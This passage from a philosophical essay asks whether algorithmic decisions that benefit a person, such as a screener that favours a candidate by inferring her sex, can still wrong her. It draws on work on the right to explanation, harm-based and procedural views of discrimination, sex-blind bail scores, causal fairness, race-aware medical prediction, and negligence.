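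In the screener case, the epistemic duty would plausibly require the employer to have good grounds for its beliefs about the candidate's abilities, and the practical duty would require it to give those abilities their proper weight when choosing whom to interview. An employer that does not know what its program responds to cannot be confident of meeting either duty. If the employer later discovers that her sex made the difference and tells her, she will have an explanation, but that does not mean it considered her application properly.

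The timing is also the best argument that the duty still holds when the decision is favourable. The employer owes the candidate consideration before anyone knows the result, and it would be strange if that duty disappeared because the program gave her a high score. Similarly, a judge who decides a case without reading the papers has failed both parties, even if the winner does not mind.

Lotteries are a difficulty for this view. An employer that draws lots among applicants who all meet the standard seems to act fairly, although the draw ignores their merits. A duty to assess each applicant right up to the final choice would imply that the lottery wrongs all of them. A more defensible duty would require the employer to consider whether its method is a suitable way to choose among these people. The employer that draws lots has done this, but the employer that uses the screener has not if it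 does not know that the program infers sex. On this version, the candidate still has a complaint despite her interview, but it is a modest one that every other applicant shares.

### Reasons that people can use

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a teacher evaluation system that the city used when deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain their dismissals. In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh uses the case to argue that people have a moral right to explanations from powerful institutions. Her account of rights, which she takes from Scanlon, requires her to show that such a right protects an important and widespread interest against a real threat, that nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and that the burden of the right is tolerable.

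Vredenburgh's argument rests on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to tell decision-makers what matters to them, adjust their conduct to the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She argues that institutions which people cannot realistically avoid, and in which some have authority over others, are fair and legitimate only if people can do these things. Her argument applies to confusing bureaucracies as well as algorithms.

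To show that explanations are necessary, Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none, though he was qualified for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father, and they could not tell from a red score alone that anything was wrong. Vredenburgh concludes that evidence is not enough, and that people need to know the rule behind a decision and the main reasons for it. To plan ahead, they also need to know what people in their position generally have to do to get the result they want.

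She has to show how institutions can give useful explanations affordably, since a simple explanation may leave out what matters, a full one may be too complicated to use, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. She proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people understand them, much as caseworkers help welfare claimants. General descriptions can be enough to expose errors. An Australian welfare system, for example, wrongly accused people of owing money because it assumed that they earned their yearly income in equal fortnightly amounts. Once campaigners publicized the method, claimants with seasonal work could contest their debts without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

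If an explanation is valuable because it lets people correct errors, there seems to be no reason to give one when the decision goes their way. A successful candidate has no rejection to appeal. Vredenburgh asks for more explanation where institutions distribute harms or entitlements than where they distribute benefits. She notes that American credit law requires lenders to give reasons only for adverse decisions, and she takes no position on whether employers owe explanations for most hiring decisions.

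But the candidate may still find an explanation useful. If she believes her record alone got her the interview, she may send the same application to ten other firms and not understand why nobody replies. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) similarly argues that even when a system is reliable, opacity can undermine people's autonomy by hiding ways they could affect the result. So the instrumental case for explanation is weaker after a good decision, but it still applies if she will face similar decisions again.

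Vredenburgh's general descriptions might not help the candidate, though. One technique Vredenburgh mentions is to build a simpler model that mimics the complex one and explain the simpler model's rules. If the screener's guess about sex matters only in a few borderline cases, the simpler model may leave it out. The candidate would then receive an explanation that is mostly accurate but omits the factor that decided her case.

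Some of the benefits of explaining a decision go to people other than the one who receives the explanation. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) lists several reasons for organizations to disclose their proxies and procedures, such as improving decisions, exposing and deterring bias, and letting people challenge errors. Bias against men would be easier to detect if the employer told every shortlisted woman that her sex had helped her. That is a good reason to tell her, but the employer would be doing it for the men's sake and would not wrong her by staying silent.

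Cordasco and Véliz doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to an explanation, even for people whom a decision harms. For an explanation to help someone contest a decision, it must be true and she must be able to check it. In their 2026 article, they argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. Hiring is often like this, since an employer may not know what it wants in a new post until it has met several applicants. In such cases, requiring full explanations would make decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz accept that organizations sometimes owe such explanations, but on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. A complaint based on fairness could still stand even if the result was good.

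### Knowing in advance which factors count

A person may also want to know the criteria before a decision, so that she can act on them. Jorgensen develops this idea in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* for policing, bail and sentencing, where critics say that statistical prediction violates a right to be treated as an individual. In one American case, a court had convicted a man of smuggling heroin on eight trips and had to estimate the total amount he had carried. The prosecution relied on the average amount seized from other smugglers at the same airport. An appeal judge rejected the estimate because the figures were about drug trafficking in general and not about him.

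Jorgensen does not think more personal detail solves the problem, because a prediction can use hundreds of facts about a person and still rest on how other people with those characteristics behaved. In her view, the right protects a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law, and the state violates it when it makes some people bear extra costs because others have broken the law. The state may therefore use a statistical predictor only if people can know what it is and can deliberately control whether it applies to them. It must also distribute any unavoidable burdens fairly, or ensure that the people who bear them gain more than they lose.

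Sex would fail this test in hiring because candidates cannot choose it. Telling applicants that the screener favours women would let them predict their results but not control them. However, Jorgensen's argument is about burdens in criminal law, where the state can detain people, and the woman selected for the job has not borne a burden. Before the employer decides, she has the same interest as anyone else in knowing which factors will count, but once it has selected her, this argument gives her little to complain about.

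### Reasons owed as a matter of respect

In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham distinguish wanting information because it is useful from another reason for wanting it. They describe an Arkansas woman who lost a job at the Red Cross because a background check confused her with someone in Illinois who faced a drug charge. Knowing about the mistake would help her contest it, which gives her a claim to the information based on practical agency, the ability to act according to one's values. Such a claim applies when a system has restricted what someone can do in an important part of her life and information would help her correct or reduce the effects.

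Their other case concerns Carmen Arroyo, who wanted her son Mikhail to move into her flat after an accident had left him unable to speak, walk or look after himself. A tenant-screening program called CrimSAFE reported to the building's manager that Mikhail had a disqualifying criminal record, but gave no details. He had never been convicted of a crime. The manager turned him away, and by the time Arroyo learned the reason, it was too late for her to use it. Rubel and colleagues argue that she was still entitled to know. Her claim rests on cognitive agency, the ability to understand one's own situation and decide what to think of it. People have this claim whenever a decision system affects a significant part of their lives, though other considerations can outweigh it. The claim is stronger if the system purports to judge them on things they are responsible for.

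On these principles, the candidate has no claim based on practical agency, because the screener has not restricted her. But she does have one based on cognitive agency, because getting a job is a significant part of her life and the screener is presented as judging her on her record. She believes her record got her the interview, which is only partly true. The philosopher Thomas Hill argued that even a kind lie can be an affront to someone's autonomy because it prevents her from understanding her situation. Rubel and colleagues extend his argument to withholding information. The extension is easiest to accept if the employer congratulates the candidate on being chosen for her achievements. It is harder to accept if the employer merely invites her to an interview, because the employer then fails to correct a false belief that it didn't cause.

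This is the strongest case for saying that an employer owes reasons to people it favours, but it depends partly on concerns about discrimination. Many trivial things may have affected the candidate's score, such as the length of her covering letter, and the employer need not tell her about all of them. Rubel and colleagues say that people have the strongest claim to the most morally salient information. Her sex is salient because relying on it is already questionable. Someone who thought it acceptable for the screener to favour women would have less reason to think that the employer must tell her. The principle also gives the tenant a weaker claim to reasons, because an extra paragraph about boiler repairs rarely affects a significant part of anyone's life, though a letter contesting an eviction might.

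### Whether human decision-makers do any better

Recruiters made opaque decisions long before they had software. They may not know why they preferred one application to another, and they may sincerely give a reason that played no part in their choice. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) review evidence of such problems in human decision-making and worry that people demand too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent other people are. If a recruiter's ordinary reasons are good enough even though nobody can inspect her brain, comparable reasons from a program should be good enough too.

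Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagree, and argue that some situations justify a higher standard of transparency for algorithms than for people. One relevant difference is that a person's explanation is partly a commitment. A recruiter who says she values team captains for their leadership experience will often try to act consistently with this in future, and her colleagues can remind her of it. Software that generates explanations for a screening program does not usually make the program follow them next time. A recruiter's reasons can therefore be worth having even if they describe her thinking imperfectly, while a program's explanation is of little use unless it is accurate from the start.

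Even if Zerilli and colleagues are right about the standard, the candidate's complaint still stands. A recruiter who unconsciously favoured women would also have failed to give her proper consideration, so the employer would not necessarily treat her better by replacing the program with a person.

Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They reject the "asymmetry thesis", which holds that people have a special claim to explanation because a machine made the decision. People happily let software choose their music and their route to work. But a patient whose overworked doctor phones to say that she needs heart surgery, without giving reasons, has as much right to an explanation as if a computer had made the diagnosis. Behind every program, there are also people who chose to use it. Under the "symmetry thesis" they defend, what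 matters is which decision was made and why.

Jongepier and Keymolen accept a right to explanation and derive it from a general right to know the reasons for decisions that seriously affect one's ability to form and carry out plans, provided that some person or institution is responsible for supplying them. Algorithms raise the issue more often only because people tend to understand them less well. By "reasons" they mean an answer to the question "what for?" rather than an account of causes. This makes the screener's case awkward. The employer could tell the candidate that the program inferred her sex from her name and her rowing, which is a cause, but not what the extra credit was for, because nobody had decided to give it.

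Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations require something that is difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, likewise consider a general right to explanation often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Taylor recommends evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes, which she thinks would better secure what people hoped to get from explanations. For the candidate, that would mean judging the screener by whether it gives good results, and an employer could pass that test without ever telling her why she was chosen.

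## The view that only effects matter

Lippert-Rasmussen and Arneson defend the harm-based account of discrimination, which gives a moral reason for Taylor's recommendation to judge automated decisions by their outcomes. On this account, a procedure is only a means to good results, and an employer or a court should choose whichever procedure produces them.

Berndt Rasmussen uses the counterfactual definition of harm, which does not require comparing a person with other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on discrimination describes an employer who has only female employees and fires one for being a woman. He treats no man better, but she is worse off than she would have been as a man. By the counterfactual definition, nobody has harmed the job candidate or the tenant, because both are better off.

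Lippert-Rasmussen and Arneson also give extra weight to undeserved harm to people who are already badly off, a position called prioritarianism. They count harm cumulatively. One employer who refuses to hire women may make little difference, but many such employers together keep women worse off as a group. Their view explains why discrimination against a disadvantaged group seems worse than discrimination against an advantaged one. It also seems to imply that nobody can wrongfully discriminate against an advantaged group, in which case the man who lost his interview would have little to complain about.

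Critics object that if each act adds almost nothing to a group's disadvantage, an employer who stops discriminating changes nothing. They also suggest that reducing social inequality may be the state's job rather than the employer's. Both objections are weaker for software. One screening program may rank applicants for hundreds of employers, so correcting it could make a real difference. Its developer is also more like a public institution than a single employer is.

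### How a helpful system can still do harm

Defenders of the harm-based account can agree that something is wrong with many helpful systems, and explain it by harm that is easy to miss when we look only at a case where the system helped someone. The obvious victims are other people, such as the rival who loses his interview to the candidate the system helped.

A procedure can also help one person and still be bad on average for people like her. A program that has learned to favour women for office jobs may also have learned to mark them down for engineering jobs, in which case the candidate benefited only because she applied for an office job. Similarly, suppose the chatbot guesses nine tenants' backgrounds correctly and saves each of them ten minutes, but misjudges the tenth, who then relies on rules that don't apply to her. The guessing may do more harm than good, even though it happened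 to help nine of the tenants.

How widely people use a system also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness describes a hypothetical case in which lending software learns to reject people called Jamila because a few people with that name did not repay their loans. Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary criterion like this is not a moral problem in itself but becomes one when every lender uses the same software, or trains its own on the same data, because Jamila then cannot borrow from anyone.

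Systems can also entrench stereotypes. Sweeney found that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely to return a result about an arrest record than searches for white-sounding names. A screener that fills shortlists for reception jobs with women may similarly lead recruiters to expect women in those jobs, even though each woman shortlisted wanted her interview.

The account can also explain why the same error seems unfair in one setting and not in another. A risk score may wrongly label more Black prisoners than white prisoners as dangerous. This seems unfair if officials use the score to decide whom to keep in prison, but not if they use it to decide whom to offer helpful services, even though the score works the same way in both cases. Proceduralists, who think that people have claims on the procedure itself, can accept that effects matter, because they claim only that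 other things matter too.

The two sides disagree about cases where no hidden harm remains. Suppose the chatbot guessed right about the tenant, rarely makes mistakes, takes nothing from anyone else and reinforces no stereotype. Or take Marta, whose hiring committee helped her for a bad reason. Arneson has suggested that society does better with a rule that forbids discrimination even in harmless cases, because discrimination usually does harm and people who judge for themselves when it is harmless will often be mistaken.

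This gives a developer a reason not to let its chatbot make silent guesses about users. But it does not show that a developer who breaks the rule wrongs the tenant. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road breaks a useful rule without wronging anybody. A defender of the view could reply that the most useful rules would give people claims against anyone who breaks those rules. The tenant's complaint would then depend on whether letting people complain about favours does any good.

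### The cost of blindness

The strongest argument for judging procedures by their effects is that a popular procedural rule, blindness, can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men with the same criminal record are awaiting trial. If released, 20% of the women and 40% of the men would reoffend. A score that leaves out sex gives everyone the average risk, 30%, while a score that includes it gives the women 20% and the men 40%. The court detains everyone whose score is above a threshold.

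| Threshold | Score | Women detained | Men detained | Released people who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Sex-blind | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 25% | Sex-aware | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 35% | Sex-blind | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 35% | Sex-aware | 0 | 100 | 20 |

At a threshold of 25%, the court detains 100 women if it uses the sex-blind score, and 80 of them would not have reoffended. By the court's own standard, all 100 should be released. The court detains the men with either score. At 35%, blindness helps the men, because the court releases all 100 of them. With the sex-aware score, it would detain them all, including 60 who would not have reoffended. If the threshold is below 20% or above 40%, both scores lead to the same decisions.

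*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows how a court could choose its threshold by dividing the harm of detaining someone by the value of preventing a crime. A threshold of 25% therefore means that preventing one crime is worth four detentions. Detaining the 100 women prevents 20 crimes, which is worth only 80 detentions, so the sex-blind score does more harm than good. At 35%, preventing a crime is worth about 2.9 detentions, so detaining the 100 men, which prevents 40 crimes, is worth about 114 detentions. The sex-aware score therefore has the better total at both thresholds. But at 25% it does better because it spares women detention without harming men, while at 35% it does better because it jails men for the benefit of people who might have become victims of crime.

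Taking sex into account can also reduce the number of people in jail. Suppose the jail has 100 places and a sex-blind court fills them at random from this group. It would detain about 50 women and 50 men and prevent about 30 crimes. A court that takes sex into account could prevent the same number of crimes by detaining 75 men and no women, which would put 25 fewer people in jail overall but 25 more men.

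Researchers have found a similar pattern in real scores. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarizes a 2016 study in which Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp examined 14,310 American federal offenders. Probation officers had scored them with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which leaves out sex. Among people with the same score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested again for any crime, and 2.27 times as likely for a violent one. A "moderate" rating meant a 37% chance of rearrest for women and a 52% chance for men. By contrast, a given score meant roughly the same risk for Black and white offenders, so leaving out race did not cause this kind of error.

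The study does not show that the score led to harsher punishment for women. The federal system uses the score to decide who should receive intensive services and does not use it in sentencing. Skeem and her co-authors also point out that researchers have checked few other instruments for this problem, and that it is unclear whether instruments that include sex avoid it.

COMPAS, a score that many American courts use, shows a similar gap. In a longer version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) reported that in Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended about 55% of the time and men with the same score about 65%. A woman with a seven was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a five. Corbett-Davies and Goel had argued that a court relying only on such scores discriminates against women, and noted that Wisconsin uses separate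 tools for each sex. They also warned that arrest records measure crime imperfectly, since the police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. If the police are quicker to arrest men than women, the true gap between the sexes may be smaller than these figures suggest.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Let *r*(*x*) be a person's risk estimated from everything known about her, and ρ(*x*) her risk estimated without the protected attribute. Suppose that people with the same ρ differ in *r*, so that the attribute adds information, and that some people are close to the threshold on both estimates. Then every blind policy produces a worse total result than the best policy, though the theorem does not establish how much worse.

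### Rules that block a trait's influence

Blindness only removes a trait from the inputs. Computer scientists have also proposed causal fairness rules, which limit how a trait can indirectly influence a decision. For example, race can affect a pupil's schooling, which affects her score on a college admissions test. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant's chance of admission would have been the same if her race had been different. Path-specific fairness allows some indirect influences and blocks others. A college might let race affect admissions through applicants' preparation, but not through their ability to afford test coaching. These rules come closer than blindness to the idea that a person's race should not determine how others treat her.

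Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, asked what happens when colleges follow them. They considered admissions officers who all want more graduates and are either neutral or favourable towards diversity. Each officer values admitting an applicant at

*u*(*x*) = (her probability of graduating) + λ · (1 if she belongs to an under-represented group, otherwise 0),

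where λ is zero or more and differs between officers. For most of the rules they studied, and for almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that follows the rule is "strongly Pareto dominated". This means that with the same number of places, the college could adopt another policy that every one of these officers would prefer. In a simulation with 100,000 imaginary applicants, each rule had an alternative that produced more graduates and a more diverse class. The best policies simply set a separate threshold for each racial group, which is an open use of race.

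One of their results is stranger. If a college sees only race and test scores, path-specific fairness can force it to give every applicant the same chance of admission. The proof is short:

1. Take the applicant with the best chance of admission, and say it is 60%.
2. The rule requires this to equal the average chance of the people she might have been if her race had been different. Their test scores vary, because race affects different people's scores differently.
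3. Nobody's chance is above 60%, so the average can be 60% only if all of these possible people have a chance of exactly 60%.
4. If they could have had any test score, then every applicant in the other racial group has a 60% chance.
5. Applicants in the first group would have belonged to the other group if their race had been different, so the rule gives them a 60% chance as well.

The college has to hold a lottery. If it also knows applicants' ages, and age is unrelated to race, it may select by age but still not by test scores. The result depends on step 4, because if a change of race would raise or lower everyone's test score by the same amount, the college could satisfy the rule by setting different pass marks for the two groups.

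In the claim that everyone would prefer another policy, "everyone" means decision-makers who care about graduation and diversity. An applicant who would win a place in the lottery, but not under the alternative, has a reason to prefer the lottery. The formula also leaves out the preferences of someone who thinks colleges owe applicants a certain kind of treatment. So the general theorem shows that following the rules sacrifices some graduation, diversity or both, and a proceduralist may be willing to accept that loss.

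The lottery result is more damaging because proceduralists have their own reasons to dislike it. They want colleges to consider each applicant properly, but a rule designed to stop race from counting has also stopped preparation from counting. This is an objection to a particular formula, though, not to the idea that applicants have claims about how a college treats them.

People who judge by effects must also decide which effects to pursue. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, discuss a programme that would pay for rides to court so that fewer people miss their hearings and end up in jail. In Boston, Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse than white residents, so their rides cost more. A programme that aimed to prevent the most missed hearings would spend more of its money on white residents, while one that offered rides to both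 groups at equal rates would prevent fewer missed hearings. The city can use data to see how much of one goal it gives up for the other, but it still has to choose between them.

### How much race adds to medical predictions

Medicine is a good setting for examining the harm of ignoring race, because the patient usually bears both the costs and the benefits of a test. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use the example of diabetes screening. Screening is worthwhile when a patient's risk exceeds the cost of the test divided by the benefit of early treatment, a threshold they set at 1.5%. Asian Americans have higher rates of diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a race-blind model underestimates their risk and overestimates that of white patients. Doctors who apply the 1.5% threshold to the model's scores in effect screen white patients at an actual risk of 1% and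 Asian patients at 3%.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimate that a race-blind model would fail to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients, although they could expect to benefit from it. For example, the model gives a slim 30-year-old Asian patient a risk of 1.15%, when the true rate for similar patients is close to 2%. The model would also recommend screening for about 9% of white patients for whom the test's expected drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

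Someone who judges a system by its effects can still reject the outcome tests that computer scientists use. With accurate, race-aware scores, the 1.5% threshold selects 81% of Asian patients and 69% of white patients, which violates demographic parity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculate that doctors could screen 75% of each group by using a threshold of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they need, and some white patients would be tested unnecessarily. Defenders of the harm-based account can therefore reject equal screening rates for the same reason that they reject blindness to race.

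Some researchers conclude that race should have no special status in medicine. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* argues on utilitarian grounds that patients of all races do better when doctors take race into account, and that doctors should use any information that improves their predictions.

But the improvement is often small. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found that including race made predictions substantially more accurate but brought surprisingly modest benefits to patients. The vast majority of people get the same recommendation either way, and for the others, having the test makes relatively little difference.

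The young Asian patient, who has a 2% risk of diabetes, shows why. A threshold of 1.5% means that the burden of the test equals 1.5% of the benefit of early treatment to someone who has diabetes. Her expected benefit is 2% of that amount, so her net gain from the test is 0.5%, or a third of the test's burden. Missing the test is therefore a small loss on average, but it is a large loss for the one such patient in fifty who has diabetes, while the other forty-nine are each spared a tiny burden.

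The same researchers later studied heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025). According to HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024), the benefit of including race was again smaller than expected, partly because most people would get the same decision without it. Coots and colleagues add that the benefit may be larger when doctors have to ration care, because the number of places then sets the threshold and patients just below it may have a lot to gain. They assumed that the race-aware models were accurate, so their results do not show how much a poor race-aware model would help.

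Other studies of particular diseases differ on how much race matters. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* measured how often a model ranks a woman who develops the disease above one who does not. The figure was 0.682 with race and ethnicity and 0.677 without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But this measures only ranking, and a model can rank patients well while underestimating the risk of a whole group.

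In lung cancer screening, by contrast, *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* found that leaving out race made the predictions less reliable and substantially reduced the number of African Americans who qualified. Under another method in the study, called counterfactual eligibility, nobody lost eligibility and more African Americans gained it.

The small benefits in diabetes screening do not carry over to jails. A patient near the threshold has little at stake on average, because she bears the costs of the test and gets its benefits, and the two nearly cancel out. When a court detains a woman near the threshold, the costs and benefits may also nearly cancel out in total, but she spends months in jail while other people get the benefit. Leaving sex out of a bail score can therefore seriously harm individuals even when its effect on total welfare is modest.

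### Justified use and hidden use

Proceduralists can accept all of these findings, which show that institutions should sometimes use a protected attribute. The argument that a helpful system can wrong someone does not require institutions to ignore such attributes. It concerns undisclosed reliance on them, which is different from justified use. A court can announce that it uses separate scores for women and men, publish the evidence, and let defendants challenge their scores. The employer in the screener's case has done none of this, and nobody has shown that women do the job better.

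An institution can also give the people affected by a justified use a reason for it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes research on family medical history, information that past racism has skewed. An algorithm that uses a patient's race can adjust for this, so doctors could tell her that they used her race to interpret the rest of her record correctly.

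A proceduralist can argue that the women in the 25% example also have a procedural complaint. The court held them to a stricter standard than men, because it detained women with a 20% risk when its threshold was 25%. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a fair score must mean the same thing for each relevant group, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his view, using a score that means a 20% risk for women and a 40% risk for men treats people differently because of their group. Lily Hu replies that no score can mean the same thing for every group people belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. Even so, if the blind score is unfair in Hedden's sense, both sides can condemn it, so the example favours neither.

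The 35% example is harder for proceduralists. The court has good evidence and hides nothing, but it detains 60 men who would not have reoffended, and it would have released them if they had been women. Jorgensen's requirement that people be able to control the factors that count against them would forbid this. Benjamin Eidelson's more permissive view allows decision-makers to rely on statistics about a person's sex if they also pay attention to how his own choices set him apart from the group. Skeem and her co-authors cite a proposal that would let courts give women lighter sanctions as long as men's remain proportionate to their offences and previous convictions. This would limit how severely a court may sanction a man, no matter how much crime a harsher sanction would prevent.

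A proceduralist who rules out any use of sex may have to accept more crime. At the 25% threshold, a court could avoid both jailing low-risk women and treating men worse by giving everyone the women's score and releasing all 200. But 60 of them would reoffend, compared with 20 under the sex-aware score. The harm-based account would weigh the 40 extra crimes against the benefit to the men who stayed out of jail.

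None of the studies directly tests the claim about silent reliance, because they compare decisions that use a trait with decisions that do not. A direct test would have to compare two clinics that use the same race-aware score and make the same recommendations, but only one of which tells its patients that the score uses race. On the harm-based account, this difference matters only if telling patients has further effects. It might help them correct mistakes in their records, but it might also do harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that race-specific scores could encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races, and that sex-specific scores could reduce trust in the courts. They accept that such effects may sometimes justify leaving the trait out, despite the drawbacks.

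Those effects could also be a reason for secrecy. If the harm comes from people knowing that a clinic uses race, the clinic might do the most good by using it and saying nothing. A defender of the harm-based account can appeal to Arneson's rules again and argue that institutions allowed to hide such things would abuse that permission. This is plausible, but a patient's claim to be told then depends on a prediction about how institutions behave. A proceduralist does not need the prediction, but has to explain what more the clinic owed a patient who received an early diagnosis and good treatment.

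## Whether a system without motives can wrong anyone

Marta's complaint is about the people on her hiring committee, who helped her because they did not want a Hispanic colleague. The résumé screener has no such wishes. If bad reasons are what make harmless discrimination wrong, the candidate's case may be quite unlike Marta's:

1. When discrimination leaves a person no worse off, it can wrong her only because of someone's reasons for it.
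2. A screening program does not act for reasons.
3. So a program that leaves a candidate no worse off does not wrong her, whatever it infers about her.

Parr traces the wrong in Marta's case to the committee's bad intentions, which fits premise 1. His earlier article with Slavny also covers reasons that fail to motivate the discriminator. The thought that the candidate deserved a judgement on her record didn't motivate the screener, but it wouldn't motivate a falling rock either. Such a failure counts against someone only if the reason could and should have moved them, so this broader account directs attention to the people who built or bought the program.

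The view Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak published in 2025 further supports the objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think bad attitudes do not generally make an otherwise permissible act wrong. They make an exception for discrimination against marginalized groups, because acting on such attitudes is part of what gives those groups a lower standing. A program without attitudes cannot act on them, and this one counted the candidate's sex in her favour.

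But accepting the objection has an awkward consequence. Suppose a recruiter wrongs women by shortlisting them because he likes having them around, and a program that produces the same shortlist does not. An employer can then stop wronging women by replacing the recruiter with software. The philosopher Linda Eggert, who writes about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, raises the more general worry that if some acts are wrong because of something about the agent, letting a machine perform them might make them permissible.

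### Bias without a motive in people

People also discriminate without having a bad reason. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) imagines that three graduate programmes in mathematics reject an applicant named Mary. The first evaluator, Mr. T, has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. The second, Ms. O, believes in equality, but Mary somehow seems less suitable to her. The third is MatGPT, a program trained on records of which past students went on to successful careers. Johnson argues that all three have the same kind of bias because each gets from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, whether through a belief, an unconscious association or a learning algorithm.

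An earlier article, Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias*, shows how a very simple program can be biased. Its training data record people's ages and label each person good or bad with computers. To classify someone new, the program finds the five people closest to her in age and gives her the label that most of them have. If most of the older people in the data are labeled "bad", an older person will get that label too, although no line of code contains a stereotype. Johnson calls this bias "truly implicit" and thinks that some human biases work in the same way. A woman who helps her elderly colleague Jan join a video call may not believe, even unconsciously, that old people are bad with computers. She may simply be matching Jan to people she has met.

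The screener could have come to favour the candidate by matching her to successful employees, most of whom were women. Suppose that Ms. O admits an applicant who "seems right", and that the applicant's sex made the difference. If this wrongs the applicant, premise 1 is false, because Ms. O had no bad reason. If it does not, the objection excuses much human bias as well as the software.

A defender of premise 1 can reply, as Eidelson does, that awareness of someone's trait may tacitly serve as a reason even for a person who would deny it. This reply may cover Ms. O, but it does not cover another of Johnson's characters, who never thinks about Jan's age but infers that Jan is bad with computers from her trust in Fox News, a channel with many elderly viewers. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) discuss a similar problem with algorithms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia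 of Philosophy, they argue that decisions based on a perfect proxy are neither direct nor indirect discrimination. No explicit representation of the trait guides these decisions, but they affect exactly the people who have it.

Johnson's comparison weakens the objection without refuting it. Her account of bias is morally neutral and also covers the visual system's useful assumption that light comes from above. The comparison therefore shows that MatGPT is biased in the way Ms. O is, but leaves open whether it can wrong Mary in the way Ms. O can. Thomas Kelly's rival account defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, which a program can commit without any motive. But bathroom scales that always read two kilos too heavy also depart from a norm, and they don't wrong anyone. A candidate assessed by a biased program has been wronged only if somebody owed her something.

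### Negligence

The obvious motives to consider are those of the employer and the developer. If the developer deliberately built in extra credit for women, we can assess its reasons as we would a recruiter's. But with learned systems, usually nobody decided to give such credit, and at most someone failed to check for it.

Moreau argues that this can be enough. On her view, someone who unjustifiably but unintentionally disadvantages a group acts negligently. Negligence is a form of disrespect, because the person has not given the group's interests the same importance as her own or other people's. It requires neither hostility nor knowledge. But her account concerns wrongs to people whom a decision disadvantages, and the candidate benefited from the employer's carelessness.

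Whether carelessness wrongs someone it doesn't harm seems to depend on what the careless person had undertaken to do. A pharmacist who hands over the right pills without checking the label lets his customer down, because she relied on him to check. Nobody relies in this way on a driver who runs a red light on an empty road. Like the pharmacist, an employer that invites applications can wrong a candidate through negligence, but only if it owes applicants the consideration that Grant, Behrends and Basl describe.

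What the employer and developer should have known also matters. Johnson mentions a program that St George's Hospital Medical School used to screen applicants, modelled closely on how its staff chose them. An investigation in 1988 found that the program unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. A developer today has little reason to be surprised that a screener has learned to use applicants' sex.

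Johnson describes three ways training data can become skewed. The sample may be unrepresentative, for instance if someone collects data on computer skills in a library on the day teenagers are teaching care-home residents to use social media. The people who label the data may be prejudiced. Or the data may accurately record a society shaped by past discrimination. A careful developer can avoid the first two problems by collecting better data, but the third will remain. Reasonable care therefore has to include testing the finished program.

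An example from face recognition suggests how demanding a negligence standard would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program that performed worse on women, which some researchers traced to its training on photographs of celebrities. Famous women wear more make-up than other women, and the program had learned to treat make-up as a sign that a face was female. The encyclopedia leaves open whether this was unfair or just a mistake. Under a negligence standard, it is enough that the developer could easily have tested the program on ordinary women and did not, even if it did not foresee the problem with make-up.

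Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) look for carelessness in the ratio of false positives to false negatives. They think fairness requires people to care equally about each group that an algorithm scores, and they treat a difference in this ratio between groups as prima facie evidence that someone did not. Their test can apply to a program without motives because it concerns whether people cared. However, the ratio depends only on results, so like the other outcome tests it cannot show whether a screener took sex into account.

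If the developer and the employer ran every reasonable test and still missed the program's reliance on sex, neither was negligent. The candidate would then need a complaint other than negligence.

### The developer and the employer

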